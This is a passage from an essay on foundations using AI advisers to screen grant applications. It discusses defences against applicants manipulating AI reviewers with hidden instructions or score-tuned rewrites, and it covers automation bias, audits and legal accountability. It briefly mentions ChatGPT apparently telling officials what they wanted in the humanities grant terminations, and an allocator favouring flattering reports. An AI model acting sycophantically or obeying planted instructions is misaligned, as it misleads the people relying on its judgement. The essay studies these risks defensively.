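The obvious defence against hidden instructions is to clean the documents. Software can compare the text in a file with what a person would see on the page, and the foundation can ask for applications in a plain web form instead of a formatted document. Both measures are cheap and add almost no work for honest applicants. Neither has any effect on an ordinary rewrite, because every word of it is visible.

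To counter the effect of charities' rewriting, the foundation could rewrite all 240 applications itself, which would cost $60 at 25 cents each. In the example above, the right order returned once both charities had rewritten their applications. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, found that rewording papers before an AI scored them partly removed the advantage of text tuned to raise its score. But a model may invent facts when it rewrites. A safer method would be for an AI to copy the important facts, such as the number of children, the cost and the evidence, into a standard form, with a reference to the passage each came from. The adviser would then score the form. Nobody seems to have tested this on grant applications, and the adviser wouldn't see any information that doesn't fit the form.

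Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Thorne and colleagues had one model play a panel of five characters, including a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods. The panel used far more computing power than a single review and found no more of the flaws. Models from different companies are a better choice, though the rewrites of conference papers raised the scores that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave.

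How a funder combines the models also matters. La Caixa flags a proposal only when all three of its models agree, so an applicant would need to sway just one of them to avoid the flag. That is tolerable because the applicant gains only a full review by experts. A funder who pays according to the scores might do better to have a person check any application whose scores differ unusually widely between models. If a hidden instruction works on a Gemini model but not on GPT-5.4, it will produce such a gap. Some honest applications will be flagged too, because models also score those differently.

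The strongest defence is to check an application's claims against outside sources. Rewriting an application can make a pilot study sound more impressive without changing what the clinic's director says on the phone or what is in the charity's accounts. Some of these checks are easy to automate. FundingClaw compares an applicant's list of publications with three public databases, and a funder could run the same kind of check on charity registrations or past grants.

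An AI can also look for contradictions in an application. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) designed an AI reviewer to find errors rather than imitate human reviews, and tested it on 1,164 contradictions they had inserted into conference papers. It detected them well but could still be manipulated. Such a check would catch an invented pilot project that contradicts the budget, but miss one that is consistent with the rest of the application.

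Outside checks take staff time, so a funder may prefer to audit a random sample. Suppose a false claim doubles a charity's chance of winning, an audit always exposes it, and the only penalty is losing the grant. Lying then raises the charity's chance of getting and keeping a grant unless the funder audits at least half of the winners. If liars were also banned from future rounds, fewer audits would be enough to deter them. But our foundation has just 20 winners, so it might as well check the main claims of all of them before it pays.

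To find out whether scores have drifted, the foundation could have experts score 20 randomly chosen applications each year without seeing the AI's marks. The experts should also score a few old applications to check that their own standard hasn't changed. If the AI's average rises from one year to the next while the experts' average stays level, applicants have probably learned what raises the AI's scores. This check works even when nobody has broken a rule. With only 20 applications, it will miss small changes but should reveal a large one.

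The most direct test of the scores is to compare them with the projects' later results. If the link between the two weakens over the years, the scores are becoming a worse guide to how projects turn out. But the results take years and cover only the projects that received money. Somebody other than the grantee also has to measure them, or the foundation will merely reward exaggeration at a later stage. The foundation could pay a laboratory to test a random sample of children at four of its 20 projects, without saying in advance which four. Independent measurement is also the main protection against an allocator that has learned to favour flattering reports.

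### The dispute over secrecy

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the details of an AI reviewer secret. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the instructions they give an AI, the model version and how they use its output. Outsiders could then test the system for bias, and authors would have more reason to trust it.

The case for secrecy is that applicants will use the same information to raise their scores. Kaneko's results partly support this. Papers whose wording had been tuned to raise one AI's scores went from an average of 2.7 to about 4.3 when that AI scored them, and to about 3.5 when a different AI did. Keeping the model secret would therefore have removed only about half of the gain.

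Secrecy also helps some applicants more than others. A charity that applies every year, or hires a consultant who has seen many decisions, will gradually work out what the AI rewards, but a first-time applicant in Bangladesh won't. Detailed feedback also shows applicants what the AI rewards. The rewriting model in the ICLR experiment worked from the AI's own review, and a foundation that lets applicants revise after seeing the AI's comments gives them most of what they need to tailor their proposals to it. But the same comments can help an inexperienced charity improve its plan.

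Most funders should probably publish their criteria and explain what the AI does, but keep its exact instructions and the test cases private until the round is over. An independent auditor could examine them in the meantime. Applicants need to know that the foundation cares about the cost per child reached, but not which phrases lead a particular model to rate that cost as low. If publishing the criteria would let anyone with a chatbot get top marks, the foundation is relying too much on the text of applications, and keeping the criteria secret would only delay the problem.

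### One model, many funders

A rejected charity can usually apply to another foundation, where different people may see its merits. This second chance is worth less if both foundations use the same AI adviser.

Suppose a good but unusual project applies to five funders, each of which has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five rely on the same model with similar instructions, the chance could be close to 30%. Each funder's error rate is 30% in both cases, so none would notice the difference from its own records. With a shared model, a rewrite or hidden instruction that gets a weak application past one funder would also probably get it past the rest.

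Baumann and colleagues consider this a reason to be stricter with AI than with people. Human reviewers are far from reliable, and experiments at the NeurIPS conference suggest that other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But different people make different errors, which partly cancel out when several people judge the same work.

Choosing different models would reduce the problem but not remove it. In the sample of 60 papers, the scores of a GPT model and a Claude model had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 for two human reviewers. Liu and colleagues had AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek score research proposals written with each company's model. All three judges ranked the writing models in the same order, and OpenAI's judge ranked OpenAI's model last. This is evidence against simple favouritism, but the judges could agree because they share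 either good judgement or a blind spot.

Human funders also share blind spots. Many prefer organisations they have heard of, and some follow a respected foundation or evaluator. One advantage of a shared AI adviser is that its developer can correct a mistake for every funder at once. But someone has to discover the mistake first, which is difficult when every funder has turned down the same projects. Funders who share an adviser could have one of them judge a random sample of applications without it, then compare that funder's choices with everyone else's.

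## Whether human reviewers correct the AI

Most funders that use an AI adviser promise that a person makes the final decision. The president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, for example, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation's financial tool, Grant Guardian, "doesn't make a decision". This promise protects applicants only if that person overrules the adviser when it is wrong and mostly accepts its advice when it is right.

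The number of times reviewers overrule the adviser doesn't show whether they are correcting its mistakes. Suppose the lead-poisoning foundation's adviser recommends rejecting 100 applications, ten of which are good. A reviewer who overrules 40 of these recommendations at random may look very independent, but on average she sends four good applications and 36 weak ones to full review. A colleague who overrules only eight, all for good applications, does a much better job.

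### The MIT Solve experiment

The best evidence from philanthropy comes from MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects that use technology to solve social problems. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment that researchers from Harvard Business School and the University of Washington ran with Solve's staff. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 applications picked at random from the 531 in a 2024 health competition. Of the screeners, 72 were Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates, and the other 156 were mostly business undergraduates.

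Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the application, or with both the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons. They had two and a half minutes per application. Solve's screeners regard three of its five criteria as factual: whether the project has a prototype, addresses the competition's question and uses technology. The other two are matters of opinion, such as whether the application is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

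People working without AI passed 68% of applications. Those who saw GPT-4's recommendation passed 62%, and those who also saw its reasons passed 57%. GPT-4 alone would have passed 42%. The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation, including decisions by people who never saw it.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
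| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Written reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an application on a matter of opinion. People working alone would have passed about three-quarters of these applications, but when shown GPT-4's reasons they passed fewer than half. The overall effect was about as large for Solve's experts as for the students, although Wagh and Hanna had written in an early summary of the project that experienced reviewers used the AI more selectively.

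Even when reviewers saw GPT-4's reasons, they passed about 35% of the applications it recommended rejecting. The AI did make them stricter, but that isn't necessarily bad, because Solve wants to screen out more than half of its applications at this stage. The researchers set GPT-4's pass mark with that goal in mind, and they call the exact threshold somewhat arbitrary.

It is less clear whether the decisions got better, and the team's successive papers differ. In the first, people who saw only a recommendation chose better projects, as rated by outside judges, than either of the other groups. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both AI groups did better than people alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on the newest version, which compares the decisions with those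 of an expert panel. Decisions improved when people saw only a recommendation, but not when they also saw reasons, because they then rejected more of the projects the panel wanted to advance.

In all three versions, adding reasons made people follow the AI more often but did not lead them to choose better projects. But the experiment used only 48 applications and a model that is now old. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes and write more convincing reasons for the ones it made.

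### Why reasons persuade without helping

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes it as a mental shortcut in which people defer to the machine because they assume it is more accurate and consistent than they are. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, recounted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants judged criminal defendants' case files before trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions.

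Reviewers may read the AI's written reasons instead of checking the application, though the reasons should help because reviewers can check them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a small eye-tracking test of scheduling software in which people looked at the AI's explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They did not accept more of the AI's advice, so reviewers do not always defer more to an AI when they check less.

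In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% but did not improve oversight. When the AI's advice was wrong, people correctly overruled it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement must have come from people accepting good advice more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions but had little effect on accuracy, however persuasive the researchers made them.

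Explanations can also lead people to overrule the AI for poor reasons. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule a recommendation when its explanation drew attention to gender, because they suspected bias. Their decisions were no more accurate than when the explanation pointed to relevant facts.

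People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*. If the adviser writes that an applicant's budget adds up to $90,000 but the request is for $120,000, a reviewer can check this in a minute. If it writes that the team has no credible plan for growth, she has to read the whole application and form her own view, which is the work the AI was meant to save her. This may be why GPT-4's reasons had the most influence on matters of opinion. Solve's screeners who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule a rejection on factual grounds that came with reasons, though they may have already disagreed and been looking for support.

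Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that motivating people to check an AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. If the foundation's adviser is wrong about one application in five, a reviewer who checks all 240 recommendations will find 48 mistakes. If it is wrong about one in a hundred, there will be only two or three to find, and she may well stop looking before she finds them.

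### What Solve handed over

Solve went on to use an AI tool in the first round of its 2025 competitions. Staff would have needed over 190 hours to screen the 2,901 applications, or about four minutes each, according to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*. The tool estimated each application's chance of passing, then passed 43%, failed 16% and left 41% for staff to decide. Foundations' usual promise therefore did not hold for the roughly 1,700 applications that the tool passed or failed by itself. Solve reports that using the tool halved the screening time.

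MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a small audit of 80 of the tool's automatic decisions. People agreed with 70 of them. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that people would have failed. These mistakes do little harm, because reviewers read the application again in the next round.

In the other two cases, the tool had failed an application that people passed. Solve reviewed both again and decided that the people had been wrong about one. The tool had been wrong about the other, but the reviewers thought that application would not have reached the semifinals anyway.

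Solve doesn't report how many of the 80 decisions were rejections, so finding only one wrongful rejection is less reassuring than it sounds. If the sample had the same mix as all the automatic decisions, about 22 were rejections. One mistake in 22 would suggest about 20 wrongful rejections among the tool's roughly 460, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 100.

Staff rejected most of the applications that the tool left to them, from 59% in the economic prosperity competition to 73% in health. Only 3% of this group reached the semifinals, and under 1% became finalists or winners. Solve is therefore considering stricter thresholds, so that the tool rejects more of the weak applications. But 3% of nearly 1,200 applications is about 36 semifinalists, and a stricter threshold could reject some of them. Solve could first check where those 36 stood in the tool's ranking.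 If nearly all of them were in the upper half, rejecting the lower half would lose few semifinalists.

The tool was better at judging applications than at explaining its judgments. In 53% of the cases where the tool and the staff both failed an application, the staff thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong. They considered 63% of its longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to the applicant, but Solve has decided not to send them yet. A reviewer who trusts a recommendation because the reasons sound right is therefore relying on the weaker part of the tool's work.

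### Stanford Impact Labs' trial

Stanford Impact Labs tested its AI tournament twice before deciding how much to delegate. The funder receives over 70 short proposals a year. Generalist reviewers cut these to about 15, which subject specialists then read. In the first test, the AI ranked more than 200 applications from the previous four years and was about as good as the generalists at picking the ones the funder eventually supported.

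This comparison favours the generalists, since a proposal they left off the shortlist had no chance of funding. Matching them is therefore a better result than it seems. But the AI agents wrote literature reviews for each proposal, and if they could search the web freely, they might have found later work by the winning projects.

The second test was closer to a real decision. The funder ran its 2025–26 round as usual and showed the AI's reports to the main decision-makers shortly before they settled the shortlist. By then, they had formed their own views. The AI's choice of projects differed slightly from theirs. Its reports included points the reviewers had missed and informed decisions about proposals near the cut-off. They also helped staff find suitable specialists and prepare interview questions.

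Stanford Impact Labs doesn't say how many decisions changed after people saw the reports. That number would be the most useful one for another funder. The design makes it easy to collect, because the staff could write down their shortlist just before and after seeing the reports. The AI's choices may also affect some fields or research methods more than others, and the staff could not tell whether this was bias or better judgement.

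The funder delegated analysis to the AI but no decisions, and applicants can opt out of the AI analysis. The staff are exploring whether the AI's reports can help them spend more time on marginal proposals. That seems the right use for the tool, since its assessments match theirs on most other proposals.

### Arranging the review

A funder can ask reviewers to score each application before they see the AI's score. This is an example of what *To Trust or to Think* (2021) calls cognitive forcing, which means making people think for themselves before they can take the machine's answer. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes document-review software that enforces this order, then shows the two assessments side by side with the passages the AI relied on. Several of Solve's screeners asked for something similar after the experiment. Deep Funding could use the same approach with its jurors.

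People still have to read everything, so the funder gains a second opinion but saves no time. Scoring first doesn't fully protect the reviewer's judgement either. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people assessed candidates alone, then made a final decision after seeing the AI's advice. They made less use of what only they knew when they could also read the AI's reasoning. A programme officer who has visited a clinic and found it half empty might likewise raise her low score after reading a fluent case for the project. The funder should at least keep both of her scores.

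Alternatively, the AI can flag specific problems without recommending a decision. The GitLab Foundation uses Grant Guardian this way. A poor financial report doesn't rule out an applicant, but staff may ask the applicant to explain it. Flags are quick to check. The main risk is that a busy reviewer may assume an application with no flags has no problems.

The AI could also argue both for and against an application. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the Solve researchers suggest testing this. A reviewer who reads both cases can't simply adopt the AI's verdict. But an LLM can write a good case for almost anything, so a hopeless application might look like a close call. I would try it first on applications near the cut-off, where there are good arguments on both sides.

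If the AI rejects applications without a person reading them, people can check some of the rejections. Keeping them to a sample is harder than it sounds. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which most people asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests started regrading all of them. They later thought of checking particular cases, such as unusual answers or tests that had narrowly failed. Choosing cases like these should uncover more mistakes per hour than a random sample. But a funder needs to check a random sample too, because only that lets it estimate how many mistakes remain among the unchecked applications.

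Whichever arrangement a foundation chooses, it can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that needs testing, because bias, workload or missing information can weaken it. The foundation could slip ten old applications into the pile, each with a recommendation it knows is wrong. If the reviewers catch only four, as the 40% in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* would suggest, the foundation's promise that a person decides protects applicants much less than they probably assume.

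### Rechecking 50 rejections out of 500

Suppose a larger foundation's AI has rejected 500 applications. Staff recheck a random 50 and find that two of them, or 4%, are good. The best estimate is then that the AI rejected 20 good applications (4% of 500), including the two that staff have now reinstated.

With so few cases, the estimate is very uncertain. The foundation can calculate a 95% interval by excluding every total for which a result at least this low, or at least this high, has a probability below 2.5%. A total of 67 is excluded because, if 67 of the 500 were good, a sample of 50 would contain two or fewer only 2.3% of the time. A total of two is also excluded, because both would turn up in the sample only 1% of the time. The resulting interval runs from 3 to 66.

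Losing three good applications would be an excellent result for most funders, while losing 66 might be a reason to stop using the tool. The staff can't tell from the audit which number is closer to the truth. Even if they had found no good applications in their sample, the same method could not have ruled out as many as 33 among the 500.

A larger sample narrows the range. If the staff recheck 200 rejections and find eight good ones, the estimate is still 20, but the range is now roughly 10 to 35. At the four minutes per application that Solve's figures imply, the recheck would take about 13 hours. A foundation with fewer rejections could combine several rounds, as long as it hasn't changed the model or the rubric in between.

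The calculation also depends on the reviewers' rechecks being right. If they mistake one weak application in 25 for a good one, they will wrongly approve about two in a sample of 50 even when the AI has made no mistakes. They may also read an application differently if they know that the AI rejected it, as la Caixa's evaluators feared. The foundation could mix the 50 rejected applications with 50 that the AI passed, hide the AI's verdicts, and have a second person read any rejected application that the first reviewer likes before multiplying the result by ten.

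## Who answers for an AI-made grant decision

Suppose a recheck finds that the lead-poisoning foundation's AI adviser rejected a good application, and the charity that sent it has since closed. The adviser has no money and no legal duty to anyone. In England and the United States, the people who run the foundation answer for the decision. They may have to show that they were entitled to delegate as much as they did and that they took reasonable care.

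### What trustees and directors may delegate

The *Trustee Act 2000*, which covers trusts in England and Wales, lets trustees authorise "any person" to perform certain functions for them. For a charitable trust, section 11 limits these to carrying out decisions the trustees have taken, investing, raising funds, and anything a minister adds by order. Choosing whom to fund is not on the list. A trust's deed can allow more, and a charity set up as a company follows its articles instead, so trustees should read these documents before they delegate the choice of grantees.

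Section 23 of the Act protects trustees from liability for an agent's mistakes if they chose and supervised the agent with reasonable care. Software is not a person in law, so it presumably can't be an agent under the Act. Trustees who run an AI themselves would therefore have to defend the grant decision as their own. They might gain the protection by hiring a company that runs the AI, if their powers allow it.

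Trustees may take advice from almost anywhere, but the Charity Commission's *Decision-making for charity trustees* tells them to check that an adviser has suitable skills, experience or qualifications, and to record the advice and how they acted on it. They remain responsible for the decision, though acting on appropriate advice is "likely to protect" them. A board also remains accountable for decisions it delegates to staff. It should not usually delegate novel or high-risk decisions, and a foundation's first grant round with an AI allocator would seem to be both.

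The Charity Commission for England and Wales addressed AI in *Charities and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It says that trustees must not delegate decisions to AI or base them on AI-generated content alone, and that it expects human oversight to prevent material errors. A strict reading rules out letting an AI divide a budget or pay recipients by itself. But the statement is a blog post, and its main example is trustees making a critical decision on AI advice without independent checks. The Commission seems unlikely to pursue a charity for letting an agent give away $5 at a time under rules the trustees had set. At the time, it did not expect to write specific guidance on AI and preferred trustees to apply its existing guidance.

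Under that guidance, trustees answer for what they could reasonably have known, so a failed grant is not in itself a breach of duty. A board that had tested its adviser on old applications and checked a sample of rejections would be in a much stronger position than one that had only read the vendor's brochure.

In the United States, state law sets most of the rules for foundation directors. New York's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law, which is fairly typical, requires directors to act in good faith and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. They may rely on reports from staff, lawyers, accountants and other persons whose expertise they trust, unless they know something that makes the reliance unwarranted. Although this provision refers to persons, a director can probably rely on a programme officer's report that draws on an AI. Her reliance is less safe if she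 has seen an audit showing that the AI invents facts.

Under federal tax law, a private foundation that gives individuals grants for study or travel must choose the recipients on an objective and nondiscriminatory basis, using a procedure that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has approved in advance. The approval lasts only until the procedure changes materially. A foundation that doesn't meet these requirements can owe a tax of 20% of each grant. Replacing a selection committee with a model looks like a material change, though this is an inference from the rule's wording, and a cautious foundation would ask the IRS first.

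### Fellowship applicants and applicant organisations

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Explicit consent is one exception, but people who consent can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

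A fellowship that pays a researcher's salary for two years would probably count as significant, and a $300 travel grant probably wouldn't. So if a European foundation let an AI reject fellowship applicants without a person reviewing their applications, it would need one of the exceptions. La Caixa's human checkers should help it avoid needing one, if their review is more than a formality.

Having a person sign off every score may not stop the scoring from counting as an automated decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a company that scores fellowship applicants for a foundation could be making the decision if the foundation nearly always follows its ranking. No court seems to have applied the ruling to grants.

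In 2025 the same court held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind it. A company can't refuse just because it calls its method a trade secret, though a court or regulator may have to weigh the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. A funder that keeps its rubric secret to prevent gaming may therefore have to tell a rejected fellowship applicant more than it planned to.

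None of this protects an applicant organisation, because the GDPR covers only natural persons, meaning human beings. If an AI rejected a charity and ten people lost their jobs as a result, the charity would still have no claim under Article 22. The people named in its application keep some rights. If the adviser wrote that the charity's director lacked experience, that comment would be her personal data, and she could ask to see it and have factual errors corrected. But that wouldn't reopen the decision about the charity.

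Research grants fall in between because the university is often the formal applicant, but the decision can make or end the career of the researcher who wrote the proposal. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the decision is about her. Britain has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions as long as people receive safeguards such as notice and human review, but keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

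### Research funders' rules on AI in review

The largest research funders restricted AI in peer review early on. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. That December, the National Science Foundation (NSF) told its reviewers not to upload any part of a proposal to unapproved AI tools. In September 2024, UKRI barred reviewers and panel members from using generative AI in their assessments. DORA found that most other funders have similar rules.

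The main reason is confidentiality. An application may contain an unpublished idea, a salary or a patient's story, and a reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot doesn't know who will store it or whether it will become training data. The NSF's wording does not rule out a tool that the agency has vetted. A funder can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. Thelwall and colleagues did this in effect when they scored UKRI's applications in a secure environment.

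The funders also want the judgement of the expert they invited, which even a private AI doesn't supply, so NIH's and UKRI's rules go further than confidentiality alone would require. But funders write all these rules to bind only reviewers. UKRI can test its own AI for a task while forbidding panel members to use ChatGPT for it. These positions are consistent, because a funder can test a single system and answer for it, but can't do the same for whatever AI tools 500 reviewers have on their laptops. Still, an applicant who reads the reviewers' rules may wrongly conclude that no AI will read her proposal.

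Funders have also begun to limit applicants' use of AI. Since September 2025, NIH has refused applications that AI substantially developed and has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator. The cap is much easier to enforce than the ban.

Private foundations have no common rule. The lead-poisoning foundation may use an AI on its applications unless it has promised not to or privacy law forbids it. It should tell applicants before they submit anything, and it should have a contract that forbids the AI's provider from training on the files.

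### The US humanities grants

In the best-documented case of officials using AI to decide on grants, the US government terminated more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. The grantees and several scholarly associations sued. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to set out what happened.

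Congress gave the chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) the power to award its grants, but the chair must normally first hear from a council of 26 private citizens with a background in the humanities. In practice, outside experts and staff also review each proposal. In early 2025, the president ordered agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion, among other things. NEH staff rated the connection of existing grants to these subjects as high, medium, low or none.

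Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, then took over. Neither had experience running grants. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then giving an explanation. He did not define DEI, and the officials did not read the applications.

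The prompt was a poor one even for its purpose, because almost anything in the humanities can be read as relating "at all" to diversity or inclusion. The model also had to answer before it explained, so its explanation could do little but justify the answer. ChatGPT marked a whaling museum's new pavilion as DEI because it would be an "inclusive and impactful experience", and the digitising of old Boston Pops concerts because it would share cultural heritage.

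Judge McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have worked out which answers the officials wanted and supplied them. This is plausible, given what is known about sycophancy, but it is conjecture, and her opinion cites no test of it. One could test it by running the same descriptions through the same model with a neutral prompt and a definition.

How much ChatGPT changed is also less clear than the headlines imply. The officials listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that they marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason. They cancelled the other 400 or so without that mark, so a "no" from ChatGPT seldom saved a grant. A "yes" did matter, since one of the officials testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list to keep. But the officials might well have cancelled most of these grants anyway and,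 judging by these numbers, ChatGPT seems mainly to have supplied reasons for doing so.

The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, didn't know that those reasons came from an AI. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". The officials rejected his advice and sent the termination letters over his name. Although McDonald was formally in charge, he had neither the information nor the power to correct the AI.

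### What the court held

In May 2026, McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment by discriminating based on viewpoint. They violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by using classifications such as race, sex and religion. And DOGE had no legal authority to terminate the grants.

The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Officials had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government could not name a case where Fox had disagreed with a rationale and kept the grant.

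The ruling doesn't bar funders from using AI. If officials had sorted the same grants by hand, for the same reason and still without authority, they would presumably have lost too. According to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, McMahon accepted that a new administration may pursue lawful funding priorities.

The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and forbade it to move the money elsewhere because of those notices, but did not order it to pay the grantees immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, so a higher court may still change the result.

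This was public money. The First Amendment restricts the government but not private foundations, which may refuse a project because they dislike its politics. Many exist to promote a point of view. But private funders are still subject to civil rights law. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that the Fearless Fund's grant contest for businesses owned by Black women probably broke a law against racial discrimination in contracts. A US foundation could face a similar claim if its AI adviser scored applicants differently by race, though it might be harder to prove that the foundation intended to discriminate.

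The court's point about the chosen instrument probably does carry over. In a small Canadian case from 2024, Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for giving wrong advice about a refund, and the tribunal made the airline pay. Neither decision binds a court that hears a case about a foundation, but a judge seems unlikely to let trustees blame a model they had selected and instructed.

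Suppose a foundation's rules say that its grants committee decides on applications. If a technology officer sets the pass mark for an AI that rejects half of them, the officer may be taking decisions that belong to the committee, so the committee should approve the pass mark.

### Records that an outsider can check

The humanities grantees learned of ChatGPT's role only because they sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, none of which mentioned AI. After the judge ordered it to search properly, it produced about 3,700 more, including the ChatGPT prompts and answers. Some evidence may be gone. The plaintiffs alleged that the acting chair and both DOGE officials had used the messaging app Signal for official business without keeping the messages, and the acting chair testified that he had set his messages to delete automatically, according to the Civil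 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system that would create such a record automatically. It is for public agencies that want to keep their rubric secret from applicants but still let an auditor check what happened. The system relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Changing a single digit in an application's budget produces a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its code.

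1. Before the round, the agency publishes the fingerprints of the model, rubric, prompt and software it has approved. Applicants can't read the rubric from its fingerprint, but the agency can no longer change it unnoticed.
2. When an application arrives, the agency records the fingerprint of the original file. Software then strips out hidden text and other invisible content, notes anything suspicious in a report, and records a second fingerprint of the cleaned version.
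3. The agency loads the model and rubric into a protected computing environment, a part of the processor that even the computer's owner can't look into. The processor takes fingerprints of what it has loaded and signs them with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. An outside verifier compares them with the published ones.
4. The model scores the cleaned application inside this environment.
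5. Before the result leaves, the environment signs a time-stamped record containing the fingerprints of both versions of the application, the fingerprints of the model and rubric, and the full output. The agency adds the record to a log that reveals any later change.

An auditor handling a complaint can then check that the agency received this file, used the approved model and rubric, and didn't alter the score afterwards. A human panel still makes the decision and records it separately, along with any disagreement with the AI.

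The design proves which process ran, but Bicakci is clear that it doesn't prove the decision was good. A biased model or a foolish rubric would pass every check. If DOGE had used such a system, the log would have kept every answer and a fingerprint of the prompt, but not the prompt itself. It would also have proved that the approved process marked the whaling museum as DEI.

Another weakness is that the cleaning takes place outside the protected environment, so an auditor has to repeat it to be sure that the software removed nothing important. An agency that keeps its own list of approved fingerprints has a conflict of interest, and Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list. The paper doesn't consider that an agency could score an application five times and log only the result it likes. Since an LLM's scores vary from run to run, this could matter for borderline applications.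 Numbering every run inside the protected environment would help, because an auditor could see if a number was missing.

Bicakci describes a design but reports no trial, so its cost and speed are unknown. A funder who rents a commercial model would also need the developer's cooperation, since she can't fingerprint a model she doesn't hold. For most foundations, a simpler record would provide much of the benefit. The lead-poisoning foundation could save each application with the exact prompt, model version, output and human decision, and send a fingerprint of the whole folder to its outside accountant on the day it makes its awards. This wouldn't prove which model ran, but the foundation couldn't rewrite the file unnoticed after a complaint.

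### What applicants are owed

Except where Europe's rules on individuals apply, the law seldom requires a private foundation to tell applicants that an AI will assess their applications, explain a rejection, or have a person review the decision. A rejected charity usually can't sue either, because enforcing a foundation's duties is mainly the job of a regulator or, in the United States, a state attorney general.

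One can argue that donors owe rejected applicants no explanation, because nobody has a right to a gift. Someone who gives $100 to one food bank owes no explanation to the others, and it isn't obvious why giving away $3 million should be different. Explanations also cost money that could go to children with lead poisoning, and they invite arguments from the applicants with the most time to argue.

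A US donor in the top tax bracket can save about 35 cents in income tax for each dollar she gives to a foundation, so a $3 million gift may cost the Treasury around $1 million. The foundation also pays very little tax on its investments. The usual argument for giving each applicant a hearing is that this makes the money partly public, but the subsidy seems a better reason for reporting to the public, for example on how the AI performed. In return for the tax relief, the law requires the foundation to serve charitable purposes, and it can do that without explaining itself to every applicant.

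A funder's effect on other people is a stronger reason for it to answer to applicants. If one foundation pays for most of the lead testing in a country, its refusal can close a clinic. Many funders using the same model can have a similar effect, because an applicant rejected by one is likely to be rejected by the others. A small foundation in a field with many funders has much less power over applicants, so it owes them less.

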